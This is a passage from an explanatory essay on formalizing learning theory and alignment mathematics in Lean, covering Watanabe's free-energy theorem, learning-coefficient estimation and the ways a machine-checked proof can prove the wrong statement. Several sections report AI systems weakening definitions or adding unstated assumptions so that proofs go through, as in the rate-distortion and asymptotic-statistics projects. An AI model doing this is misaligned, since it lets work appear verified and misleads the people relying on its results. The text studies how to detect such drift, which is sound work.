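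The main theorems concern perfect fields of positive characteristic and the integers, so they do not directly cover the real numbers, which have characteristic zero. But if the result over the integers holds for shapes of every dimension, it also gives resolution for polynomials with real coefficients by a standard argument. A system of polynomials has finitely many coefficients, so one can treat them as extra variables, include any polynomial relations among them, resolve the larger shape over the integers, and then restrict the result to the original coefficients.

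That would leave two gaps. Watanabe's theorem allows analytic functions as well as polynomials. It also requires K itself to become a monomial, whereas basic resolution only replaces the set where K = 0 with a smooth shape. The stronger property follows from principalization, which *Principalization of ideals using desingularization* (2026) derives from a suitable method of resolving hypersurfaces inside a larger space. According to the paper, principalization generally seems to take more work than resolution.

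Lean now has much of the surrounding algebraic geometry. In November 2026, Axiom Math's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announced a Lean version of the entire 7,500-page reference work, in about 16 million lines. Axiom Math separates code that a person has checked against the original from AI-written code not yet reviewed, though Lean checks the proofs in both. However, the Stacks Project proves resolution of singularities only for surfaces.

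There is less formalized work on the analytic side. *Foundational theorems in local complex-analytic geometry* contains Lean proofs of four basic results about complex analytic functions near a point. One shows that, after a linear change of coordinates, such a function is a nonvanishing factor times a polynomial in one variable with analytic coefficients. AI agents wrote the proofs, and the project claims no outside human review. Using these results in singular learning theory would require adapting them to real functions.

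Hironaka's case, characteristic zero, is easier than positive characteristic, and mathematicians have greatly simplified the proof since 1964. *Resolution of singularities for the dynamical mathematician* (Abramovich, 2025) explains to non-specialists why the proof works. A Lean proof may therefore need far fewer than 4.5 million lines.

### The other prerequisites

**Meromorphic continuation**, which extends ζ beyond the region where its integral converges, is a smaller obstacle. Mathlib defines meromorphic functions and already extends the Riemann zeta function in this way. Once K is a monomial, the remaining steps use only calculus. For polynomial K, Joseph Bernstein's 1972 method avoids resolution of singularities. If K = w², for instance, the second derivative of w^(2z+2) is (2z + 2)(2z + 1)w^(2z). Integrating by parts then expresses ζ(z) through an integral with z + 1 in place of z,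 which converges for more values of z. Bernstein proved that every polynomial has such an identity.

The theory of **empirical processes** such as ξₙ is partly formalized. Zhang and colleagues bounded the size of these processes in Lean, and *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (2026) addresses their limiting behavior.

A proof of Watanabe's theorem would have to combine several such projects, and independent Lean projects quickly become incompatible. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) describes an archive of 211 finished projects that AI agents keep compatible with one another. One Lean upgrade broke 100 of the 143 projects then in the archive, and the agents repaired them.

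### Cases that need no general resolution theorem

λ is also the least upper bound of the numbers s for which ∫ K(w)⁻ˢ φ(w) dw is finite, so defining it doesn't require poles or charts. For K = w₁² + w₂² the integral is finite exactly when s < 1, and for K = w₁²w₂² exactly when s < 1/2. Lean can express this definition with the integral that allows infinite values. A proof about a particular K can then use an explicit change of variables, as in the three-parameter example.

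For the two-weight network, even the full free-energy formula needs only a one-dimensional integral. Let every input be 1 or −1, let the output be standard normal noise, and write t for w₁w₂. The excess loss on the sample satisfies

nKₙ = nt²/2 − √n · t · Z

where Z is a single standard normal number. The weights appear only through their product, so there is no random function to control. With a uniform prior on the square, Rₙ converges in distribution to log 4 − ½ log 2π − Z²/2. This would be a good first theorem for a Lean project, because it includes the singularity, the log log n term and the randomness.

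Linear networks, whose layers only multiply by matrices, are the largest family with known coefficients. Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, notes that exact values are known for particular models, such as reduced-rank regression (a linear network with one hidden layer), but that no method applies broadly. The paper gives a formula for the local value at many of the points where the set of best parameters is smooth. Each of these values is an upper bound on λ, because λ is the smallest of the local values.

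In 2024, Miki Aoyagi published a formula for λ in linear networks of any depth. λ can be far smaller than half the number of parameters. For example, a linear network with one input, 1,000 hidden units and one output has 2,000 parameters, but its λ is 1/2 instead of 1,000. The network just multiplies its input by one number, so near a typical best setting of the parameters, only one direction in parameter space changes the function.

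### Measuring λ in trained networks

No comparable formula exists for a language model, so researchers estimate λ by sampling. The method comes from Watanabe's 2012 paper, which flattens the posterior by raising each likelihood to the power β = 1/log n. The average of nLₙ(w) over the flattened posterior is nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n to leading order, so subtracting nLₙ(w₀) and dividing by log n gives an estimate of λ. The proof uses resolution in the same way as the proof of the free-energy theorem.

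Edmund Lau and colleagues adapted the method to single trained networks in 2023. Their local learning coefficient describes the neighbourhood of one parameter setting w\*. A sampler starts at w\* and takes gradient steps with added noise, while a penalty keeps it nearby. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · (average of Lₙ(w) over the samples − Lₙ(w\*))

In 2024, Zach Furman and Lau tested this on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the exact values are known, and found the estimates accurate. This is good evidence that the sampler can work at scale, although linear networks have much simpler loss surfaces than language models.

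With a finite number of examples, even a perfect sampler can give an estimate that differs from λ. Let K = w⁴ + 0.0001w². The second term dominates near 0, so λ = 1/2. But with a million examples, the samples spread far enough from 0 for w⁴ to dominate, and a perfect sampler gives about 0.25. That number is arguably more useful for predicting behaviour at that sample size, but it isn't the λ of the theorem. Researchers who use the estimator mostly compare values between networks or training steps instead of relying on the absolute numbers.

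The local coefficient is meaningful only if w\* is a local minimum of the expected loss, and a network in the middle of training usually isn't at one. If the loss falls in some direction from w\*, the average nearby loss can be below Lₙ(w\*), which makes the estimate negative.

### Phase transitions and stages of training

Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and others proposed developmental interpretability in 2023, which aims to find the stages in which a network's internal structure forms. Finding these stages might reveal a dangerous capability or goal as it appears. Watanabe's 2024 review reports that researchers are building a theoretical foundation for AI alignment on singular learning theory.

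The theoretical basis is a trade-off between loss and λ. Suppose one region of parameters encodes a shortcut that works on most of the data, and another encodes the intended rule. The shortcut's expected loss is 0.01 higher, but its λ is 10, compared with 50 for the intended rule. Ignoring the smaller terms, the intended rule has lower free energy when 0.01n > 40 log n, which holds once n, the number of examples, exceeds about 42,600. Around that number, most of the posterior moves from the shortcut to the intended rule, a switch called a Bayesian phase transition.

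The calculation applies the free-energy formula to each region separately, but the shortcut region may not meet the formula's conditions. According to Watanabe, the fourth condition holds if the model can represent the true distribution or is regular, but can fail otherwise. No parameter in the shortcut region represents the true distribution, and in a neural network the region is probably singular.

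The formula can fail badly even for a model with one parameter w. Suppose the data are points in the plane, normally distributed around (0, 1) with variance 1 in each direction, and the model places the centre at (w, w²/2). Its excess loss is exactly w⁴/8, so λ = 1/4, and for a million examples the formula predicts a penalty of about 3.5. But f contains noise proportional to w, so the mean of f² is about w², far larger than w⁴/8 near 0. If the sample's average horizontal position is one standard error above 0, the free energy is about 90 below nLₙ(w₀) instead of 3.5 above it. The discrepancy grows like the cube root of n. A theorem about phase transitions would have to rule out such cases.

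Bayesian phase transitions occur as the number of examples grows, whereas training usually passes through its stages as the number of steps grows. Zhongtian Chen, Lau and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that the transitions in training have Bayesian counterparts. They studied a small network that compresses its inputs into two dimensions, where some solutions form regular polygons. The polygon that dominated the posterior changed with the sample size. Training runs passed near the same kinds of solution, with loss falling and estimated λ rising along the way.

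Hoogland and colleagues then tracked λ̂ through the training of a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters. They used plateaus in the estimate to divide training into stages. The stages matched changes they measured separately, as the network learned common pairs of tokens, then longer phrases, and later formed the circuits that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. This supports λ̂ as a measuring tool but doesn't directly test the conjecture, which would require sampling the posterior at many values of n and looking for the same transitions.

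### Can gradient descent follow the posterior?

Watanabe's review equates noisy gradient descent with the Langevin equation from physics. With the right kind of noise and unlimited time, this process samples from the posterior. But in practice the noise comes from the choice of training examples, and training stops long before the process could explore all the parameters.

In the two-weight network, the posterior and gradient descent can settle at different points. As n grows, the posterior concentrates at the origin because m is 2 there and only 1 elsewhere on the cross. Gradient descent on K with very small steps keeps w₁² − w₂² constant, so a run that starts at (2, 1) ends at (√3, 0), however many examples there are. Both points give the same function, so the difference is harmless here, but a general theorem would need assumptions that account for such differences.

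Joar Skalse made a broader objection in 2023, arguing that singular learning theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalize. A low λ means that many parameters of a particular architecture give nearly the same function, but it doesn't show that the function suits real data. One could design an architecture that makes useless functions simple. The λ/n formula is consistent with this objection because its λ depends on the true distribution, so it implies fast learning only if the truth is simple for the architecture. Defenders can reply that λ̂ may still be useful for detecting changes inside a network, even if the theory doesn't explain why networks learn well.

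Some evidence suggests that the posterior is a reasonable guide to where training ends. In 2021, Chris Mingard, Skalse and colleagues found that how often stochastic gradient descent reached particular functions correlated strongly with the functions' estimated Bayesian probabilities. Those experiments covered only the final function, not the order of the stages that lead to it.

Recent theory has made more progress on finite samples than on training. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) calls Watanabe's theory inherently asymptotic and uses λ in bounds that hold for a finite number of examples. This answers the objection that real networks may be far from the asymptotic limit, but the bounds still describe a posterior rather than a training process. *Dead Directions* studies training trajectories as they approach a singular minimum. It proposes using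 the gap there between loss on new data and training loss to estimate the singular fluctuation, a second constant in Watanabe's theory. This is closer to actual training, but it doesn't show that the trajectory follows a series of Bayesian transitions.

Even if the conjecture were proved, alignment researchers could not use the learning coefficient alone to tell what a network has learned. The coefficient is a single number, so a sudden change in it can reveal that the network has reorganized, but not whether the new structure is a grammar rule or a harmful goal.

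### Grades

| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Watanabe's free-energy formula | Precise but lacking prerequisites | The proof needs resolution of singularities for real analytic functions |
| The same formula for the two-weight network | Statable now | The proof needs only a one-dimensional integral |
| Aoyagi's coefficients for deep linear networks | Statable now | K is a polynomial for these networks, and an integral defines λ |
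| Exact sampling with β = 1/log n recovers λ in the limit | Precise but lacking prerequisites | The proof uses the same resolution theorem |
| λ̂ measures the learning coefficient throughout training | Informal | A network that isn't at a local minimum has no agreed coefficient |
| Stages of gradient descent follow Bayesian phase transitions | Informal | No agreed rule matches training steps with sample sizes |
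| Tracking λ̂ will reveal dangerous goals as they form | Informal | No definition connects a change in λ̂ to a goal |

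## When a checked proof proves the wrong statement

The kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant, so it can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. This happened with two theorems from earlier sections. Li's utility theorem applies only to agents that are indifferent between all lotteries, and the constants in a regression theorem can depend on the data. Several papers from 2026 cover how such mistakes arise and how people can catch them.

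### How a valid proof can mislead

A theorem is vacuous if nothing can satisfy its hypotheses. This uncompiled example looks like a safety guarantee:

```lean
theorem deployment_is_safe {Action : Type} (harm : Action → ℝ)
    (small : ∀ a, ∀ ε : ℝ, harm a < ε) (a : Action) : harm a = 0 :=
  absurd (small a (harm a)) (lt_irrefl (harm a))
```

Here `harm` gives the expected harm of each action. The author meant `small` to state that the harm is below every positive tolerance ε, but forgot to require ε > 0. The assumption therefore also applies when ε equals the harm, which would make the harm less than itself. The last line derives the conclusion from this contradiction, and could derive `harm a = 1000000` in the same way. The file contains no `sorry`, and `#print axioms` would show nothing unusual.

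An author can also make the hardest step of an argument a hypothesis of the theorem, as Li, Tsetlin and Wang did in their theorem on additive utilities. `#print axioms` lists axioms but not hypotheses, so a reader has to find the assumption in the theorem's statement. Such a theorem can still be true and useful, as long as nobody presents it as the full result.

A statement can also look right but mean something else because of the definitions it uses. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that translates "3/2 = 1.5" into Lean without specifying the type of number. Lean then defaults to whole numbers, where division drops the remainder, and the system may end up proving 3/2 = 1.

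Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, describe a less obvious case. Let n be the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. No such n exists, because every number is itself plus 0. But Lean's function `sInf`, which finds the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, returns 0 for an empty set. Lean therefore takes n to be 0 and accepts theorems about 1/(n + 1) as if n existed. Lean also defines the integral of a non-integrable function as 0, which creates the same kind of problem.

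Bastounis and colleagues also show that no program, even one that could solve the halting problem, can decide in general whether a definition like this one picks out a number. They conclude that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. That seems too strong, because a translator doesn't need to know whether the number exists. It can use `Nat.find`, which requires a proof that some number qualifies, and put `sorry` in place of that proof, so everyone can see that it is missing.

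### A weaker definition in rate-distortion theory

Rate-distortion theory studies how far one can compress data if some loss of accuracy is acceptable. *Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification* (Yan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves the theory's central theorem in Lean for data with finitely many possible symbols.

A code maps each block of n symbols to one of M messages, and a decoder turns the message back into a block. The rate of the code is (log M)/n. A pair (R, D) is achievable if there is a sequence of longer and longer codes that meets two conditions:

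- Every code has a rate of at most R.
- The average distortion per symbol is at most D in the limit.

For each D, the theorem gives a threshold rate. Every rate above the threshold is achievable, and no rate below it is.

The team wrote the definitions and the main statement first, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and checked them against the mathematics before using AI to complete the proof. When they then turned to the borderline case, where R equals the threshold, the AI system used a weaker definition of "achievable", which requires the rates to be at most R only in the limit. A sequence of codes with rates R + 1/n would qualify, even though every rate exceeds R.

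This change removes the difficulty of the borderline case. Rates slightly above the threshold are already known to be achievable, so one can choose codes whose rates approach R. Under the original definition, no code may exceed R, so the proof instead mixes the best compression scheme with a small share of output that ignores the input. This lowers the information that the scheme must transmit to below R and raises the distortion only slightly.

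Yan and colleagues found the substitution by reading the statement carefully. They restored the original definition and proved the stronger result in Lean. The introduction to their paper still describes the weaker result.

The finished theorems imply that the two definitions allow the same pairs when R ≥ 0. No rate below the threshold is achievable even under the weaker definition, and the strong theorem covers every rate at or above the threshold. But this equivalence depends on the result that the AI system had avoided proving.

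### Extra assumptions in asymptotic statistics

An AI system that can't finish a proof may add an assumption that makes the proof easier. *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* calls this "hypothesis laundering" when the assumption goes into the theorem, and "definition drift" when it goes into a definition that the theorem uses. The paper describes a team of AI agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, that translated parts of a standard textbook on how statistical methods behave with large samples into a form a computer can check.

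A manager assigns work to agents in seven specialist roles. One of these, the Auditor, keeps a table with a row for every assumption of a main theorem and every condition in the definitions behind it. Each row gets one of four labels:

| Label | Basis for the assumption | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High-confidence | The textbook states it, and the row quotes the passage | The loss function is lower semicontinuous |
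| Implied | The textbook's wording presupposes it | "Has a covariance matrix" requires a finite second moment |
| Lean artifact | Lean needs it to express the concept | A function is measurable |
| Potential drift | The textbook gives no basis for it | The loss grows without limit |

By default, the agents must remove any assumption that could make the formal statement drift from the original. They can ask a person to accept such an assumption only if they have evidence that the theorem needs it.

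The full audit has seven checks. Software can handle two of them, the searches for `sorry` and for extra axioms. The other five need the Auditor's judgement. Four of these compare the hypotheses, type constraints, definitions and conclusion with the textbook. The fifth tests whether all the assumptions can hold at once, and would catch `deployment_is_safe`.

The audit caught extra assumptions in a proof of the local asymptotic minimax theorem, which gives a lower bound on any estimator's worst-case loss. The textbook version covers every "bowl-shaped" loss function. While following a flawed proof plan, the agents added four assumptions, including that the loss grows without limit as the error grows. That assumption excludes many ordinary loss functions, such as one that equals 1 for any error above a fixed size and 0 otherwise. The proof still compiled with no `sorry` and no extra axioms.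 The Auditor found no basis for the four assumptions in the textbook, and the agents then found a proof that didn't need them.

In work on another theorem, the audit rejected two unsupported assumptions. A later attempt moved them into the definitions of a "tangent set" and of differentiability, so they no longer appeared in the theorem's list of assumptions, and the file still compiled. The Auditor found the extra conditions by comparing the two definitions with the textbook's. No small repair was possible, so the proof needed a new strategy.

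The finished library has about 80,700 lines of Lean and five main theorems, none with an assumption labelled as potential drift. The audit records where each assumption comes from, but a theorem can pass it and still be less general than the textbook's. The minimax theorem in Lean requires a lower semicontinuous loss and estimators that satisfy uniform tightness. The textbook imposes these restrictions at the start of its proof but leaves them out of the theorem. For the theorem with the altered definitions, the Lean version covers tangent sets that form a linear space, whereas part of the textbook version allows any convex cone.

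The evidence for the method consists mostly of errors it caught, which can't show how many it missed. The Auditor is a language model, so it may also misread the textbook.

### A correct theorem with a different written proof

Even when a formal theorem matches the written one, its Lean proof may differ from the written proof. Bastounis and colleagues found this in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem. One lemma in the written paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean lemma needs m + 5. The Lean proof also replaces a bound on a term involving pressure with a different formula, which it derives by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean proof doesn't establish that the written proof is right, not that the written proof is wrong.

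The effect was reproduced with a school-level example. ChatGPT was asked to translate into Lean a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof relied on the false factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², but ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who checked only whether the Lean file compiled would have concluded that the original proof was sound.

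A difference between a paper and its Lean version matters more in alignment theory, where people may want to build a system from the steps of the proof, than it does to someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true. For example, the debate protocol's constants in Lean differ from those in the paper.

### Fixing the statement in advance

The most direct safeguard is for a person to write the statement and for software to prevent the prover from changing it. Lean's Comparator checks for such changes by comparing the prover's solution with the trusted author's challenge file. According to its documentation, Comparator's guarantees assume that the kernel is correct and that the submitted code can't escape its sandbox. A user can add a second kernel, so that both would have to accept a false proof for it to pass.

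Rute (December 2025), in *Does anyone use Comparator?*, described the tool as a beta version at best but strongly encouraged people to try it. Comparator has since become the only check on solutions in Lean Eval, a benchmark in which people write the problem statements.

Comparator would have stopped all the substitutions in the statistics project, as well as the borderline case in rate-distortion theory, if the correct theorems and definitions had been in challenge files from the start. But it does not protect against mistakes in the challenge file. For example, it would accept the three-line proof of `deployment_is_safe` if that theorem were the challenge.

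Authors can look for such mistakes with sanity-check lemmas, small theorems that should be easy to prove if the definitions are right. One kind gives an example that satisfies all the hypotheses. For `deployment_is_safe`, the author would quickly find that no harm function satisfies `small`. With the condition ε > 0 restored, a function that is always 0 works.

A satisfiable theorem can still be too weak, so authors also need to test it on examples that should fail. The regression theorem fails such a test because its printed conclusion holds even for a method that ignores the data. A sequence of codes that all exceed the permitted rate is a useful test of the weaker definition of achievability. These tests take little effort, but someone has to think of the right one, and Yan and colleagues found their problem by reading instead.

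### How much a person has to read

A large Lean project can contain thousands of definitions and lemmas, most of which don't affect what its main theorem means. Yanahama and Sannai built Lean Atlas, which shows how these definitions and lemmas are connected. They also built the Lean Compass algorithm, which selects the ones a person should read.

Lean Compass starts from a theorem's statement and includes every definition that the statement mentions, then every definition or theorem that those definitions use, and so on. It ignores anything that appears only in the proof of a theorem, because the kernel has already checked that. It keeps the full content of definitions, since a change there can alter the meaning of the statement, and it always includes any axioms the project adds. Yanahama and Sannai tested it on six projects:

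| Project | Average reduction | Example: items before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Prime number theorem | Over 99% | 309 to 1 |
| Carleson's theorem on Fourier series | 96.2% | 1,963 to 5 |
| Brownian motion | 94.4% | 227 to 14 |
| PhysLib, a physics library | 69.0% | 196 to 94 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, six milestones | 59.8% | 23 to 16 |
| XMSS, a cryptographic signature scheme | 27.3% | 9 to 8 |

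Computer checking saves a reader a lot of work when a short statement has a long proof, but little when most of the project consists of definitions. Alignment theory is likely to resemble the cryptography project more than the prime number theorem, because a theorem about debate or power-seeking needs definitions of the players, their information, the environment and success, and a reader has to check all of them.

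The percentages are based on the number of items, and one difficult definition may take longer to check than a hundred simple ones. Lean Compass also treats Lean's standard library and Mathlib as trusted, so neither `sInf` nor the integral appears on the reading list. Both have correct definitions, but a reader who doesn't know their conventions can still misunderstand a statement that uses them.

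Another way to save time is to let AI systems check the statements. In *LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, 2026), a language model compares each Lean statement with the source document and either approves it or returns it for redrafting. The system locks the approved statements before it starts on the proofs to prevent later changes, but whether they match the source still depends on how well the model reviewed them.

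AI reviewers have a mixed record at best. Bastounis and colleagues report that Meta announced Lean translations of 26 mathematics textbooks in spring 2026, with 45,000 verified declarations. Other AI systems had done most of the checking for faithfulness. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, looked at one book for which Meta reported that 56% of the target statements were formalized, and could not find one formalized statement without a fatal error. Another reader found that the successful parts of the algebraic geometry translation were exactly the results that Mathlib already had.

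These reports cover individual books, so they don't give an error rate for the whole collection. There also doesn't seem to be a good estimate of how often human reviewers miss a mistranslation. In Garg's economics library, people had reviewed too few of the translated statements to say much about the rest.

### A proposal for AI safety mathematics

A proposal on Manifund, a website where people can fund projects directly, would apply several of these safeguards to alignment theory. The proposer, a mathematician with some Lean experience, would work alone. Possible targets include the work of John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy, research from the nonprofit LawZero, and older MIRI topics such as quantilizers and logical induction.

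The main rule is that a person writes all definitions, theorem statements and conjectures without AI assistance, while AI systems write most of the proofs. The author gives a practical reason for this, having seen Claude Code occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. For each piece of research, the project would publish:

- a short article in ordinary mathematical language with only the definitions and statements, and notes on any differences from the source
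- a Lean file, also written by a person, with sanity-check lemmas and with `sorry` in place of all but trivial proofs
- any finished proofs, with a configuration file that lets readers run Comparator on them

If time allowed, the author would also test how well people can spot deliberately misleading formalizations, with and without help from AI. This could supply some of the missing error rates. Another idea is to offer bounties for proofs and use Comparator to decide who gets paid.

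The minimum budget was $7,000 for two months and the maximum was $30,000 for six. By July 28, 2026, the project had received no bids.

The proposal acknowledges its main weakness, which is that theoretical AI safety is "more bottlenecked by coming up with good definitions and conjectures" than by proving them. Researchers would like to prove that an AI system is safe, but they have no good mathematical definition of "safe". The proposal argues that the project's skills and tools would still be valuable, because future AI systems may be able to prove almost any precise conjecture but still be hard to trust to word it correctly.

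### Short proofs and hidden assumptions

The case for formal proofs is stronger when a proof is much longer than its statement. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) argues that Lean offers a form of scalable oversight, in which people can supervise reasoning too long for them to read. A person checks the short statement, and Lean's kernel checks the long proof. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, while the Lean proof that Claude produced in September 2026 has 13.4 million lines. Miranda accepts that checking the translation into Lean takes work, and considers a valid proof of the wrong statement worse than no proof.

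In much of agent foundations, the branch of alignment theory that studies idealized agents, the proofs are short and the difficulty is in the definitions and models. The bound on a quantilizer's cost has a one-line proof, but the definitions behind it have to handle ties, remainders and infinite costs. Löb's theorem has a nine-line proof, and the debate about the Löbian obstacle concerns the model of the agent. Sceptics argue that proof assistants would add little, because long and intricate proofs aren't what holds the field back. They also warn of a false sense of security, since a proof assistant doesn't check whether a theorem's assumptions are right.

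The sceptics are right about the main difficulty, but short proofs in this field have also contained mistakes. Examples are Carey's theorem on unlimited hidden benefits, an early version of the main theorem on prover-estimator debate, and the published proof for doubly efficient debate.

Writing a formal statement also forces an author to list assumptions that prose can leave out. For the Rademacher bound, Sonoda and colleagues had to state a combination of conditions that they didn't find in any textbook. Alignment researchers could list the assumptions behind each proposed safety method and compare the methods by how plausible those assumptions are. They could then dispute an assumption such as "training on text alone never produces strategic behaviour" and, once somebody defined "strategic", test it experimentally.

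Most of this benefit goes to whoever writes the statement, even if the proof is never finished. If an AI system writes both the statement and the proof, and nobody reads the statement closely, the researchers may learn nothing about their own assumptions. This is a good reason to keep the Manifund proposal's rule even if AI systems become reliable translators.
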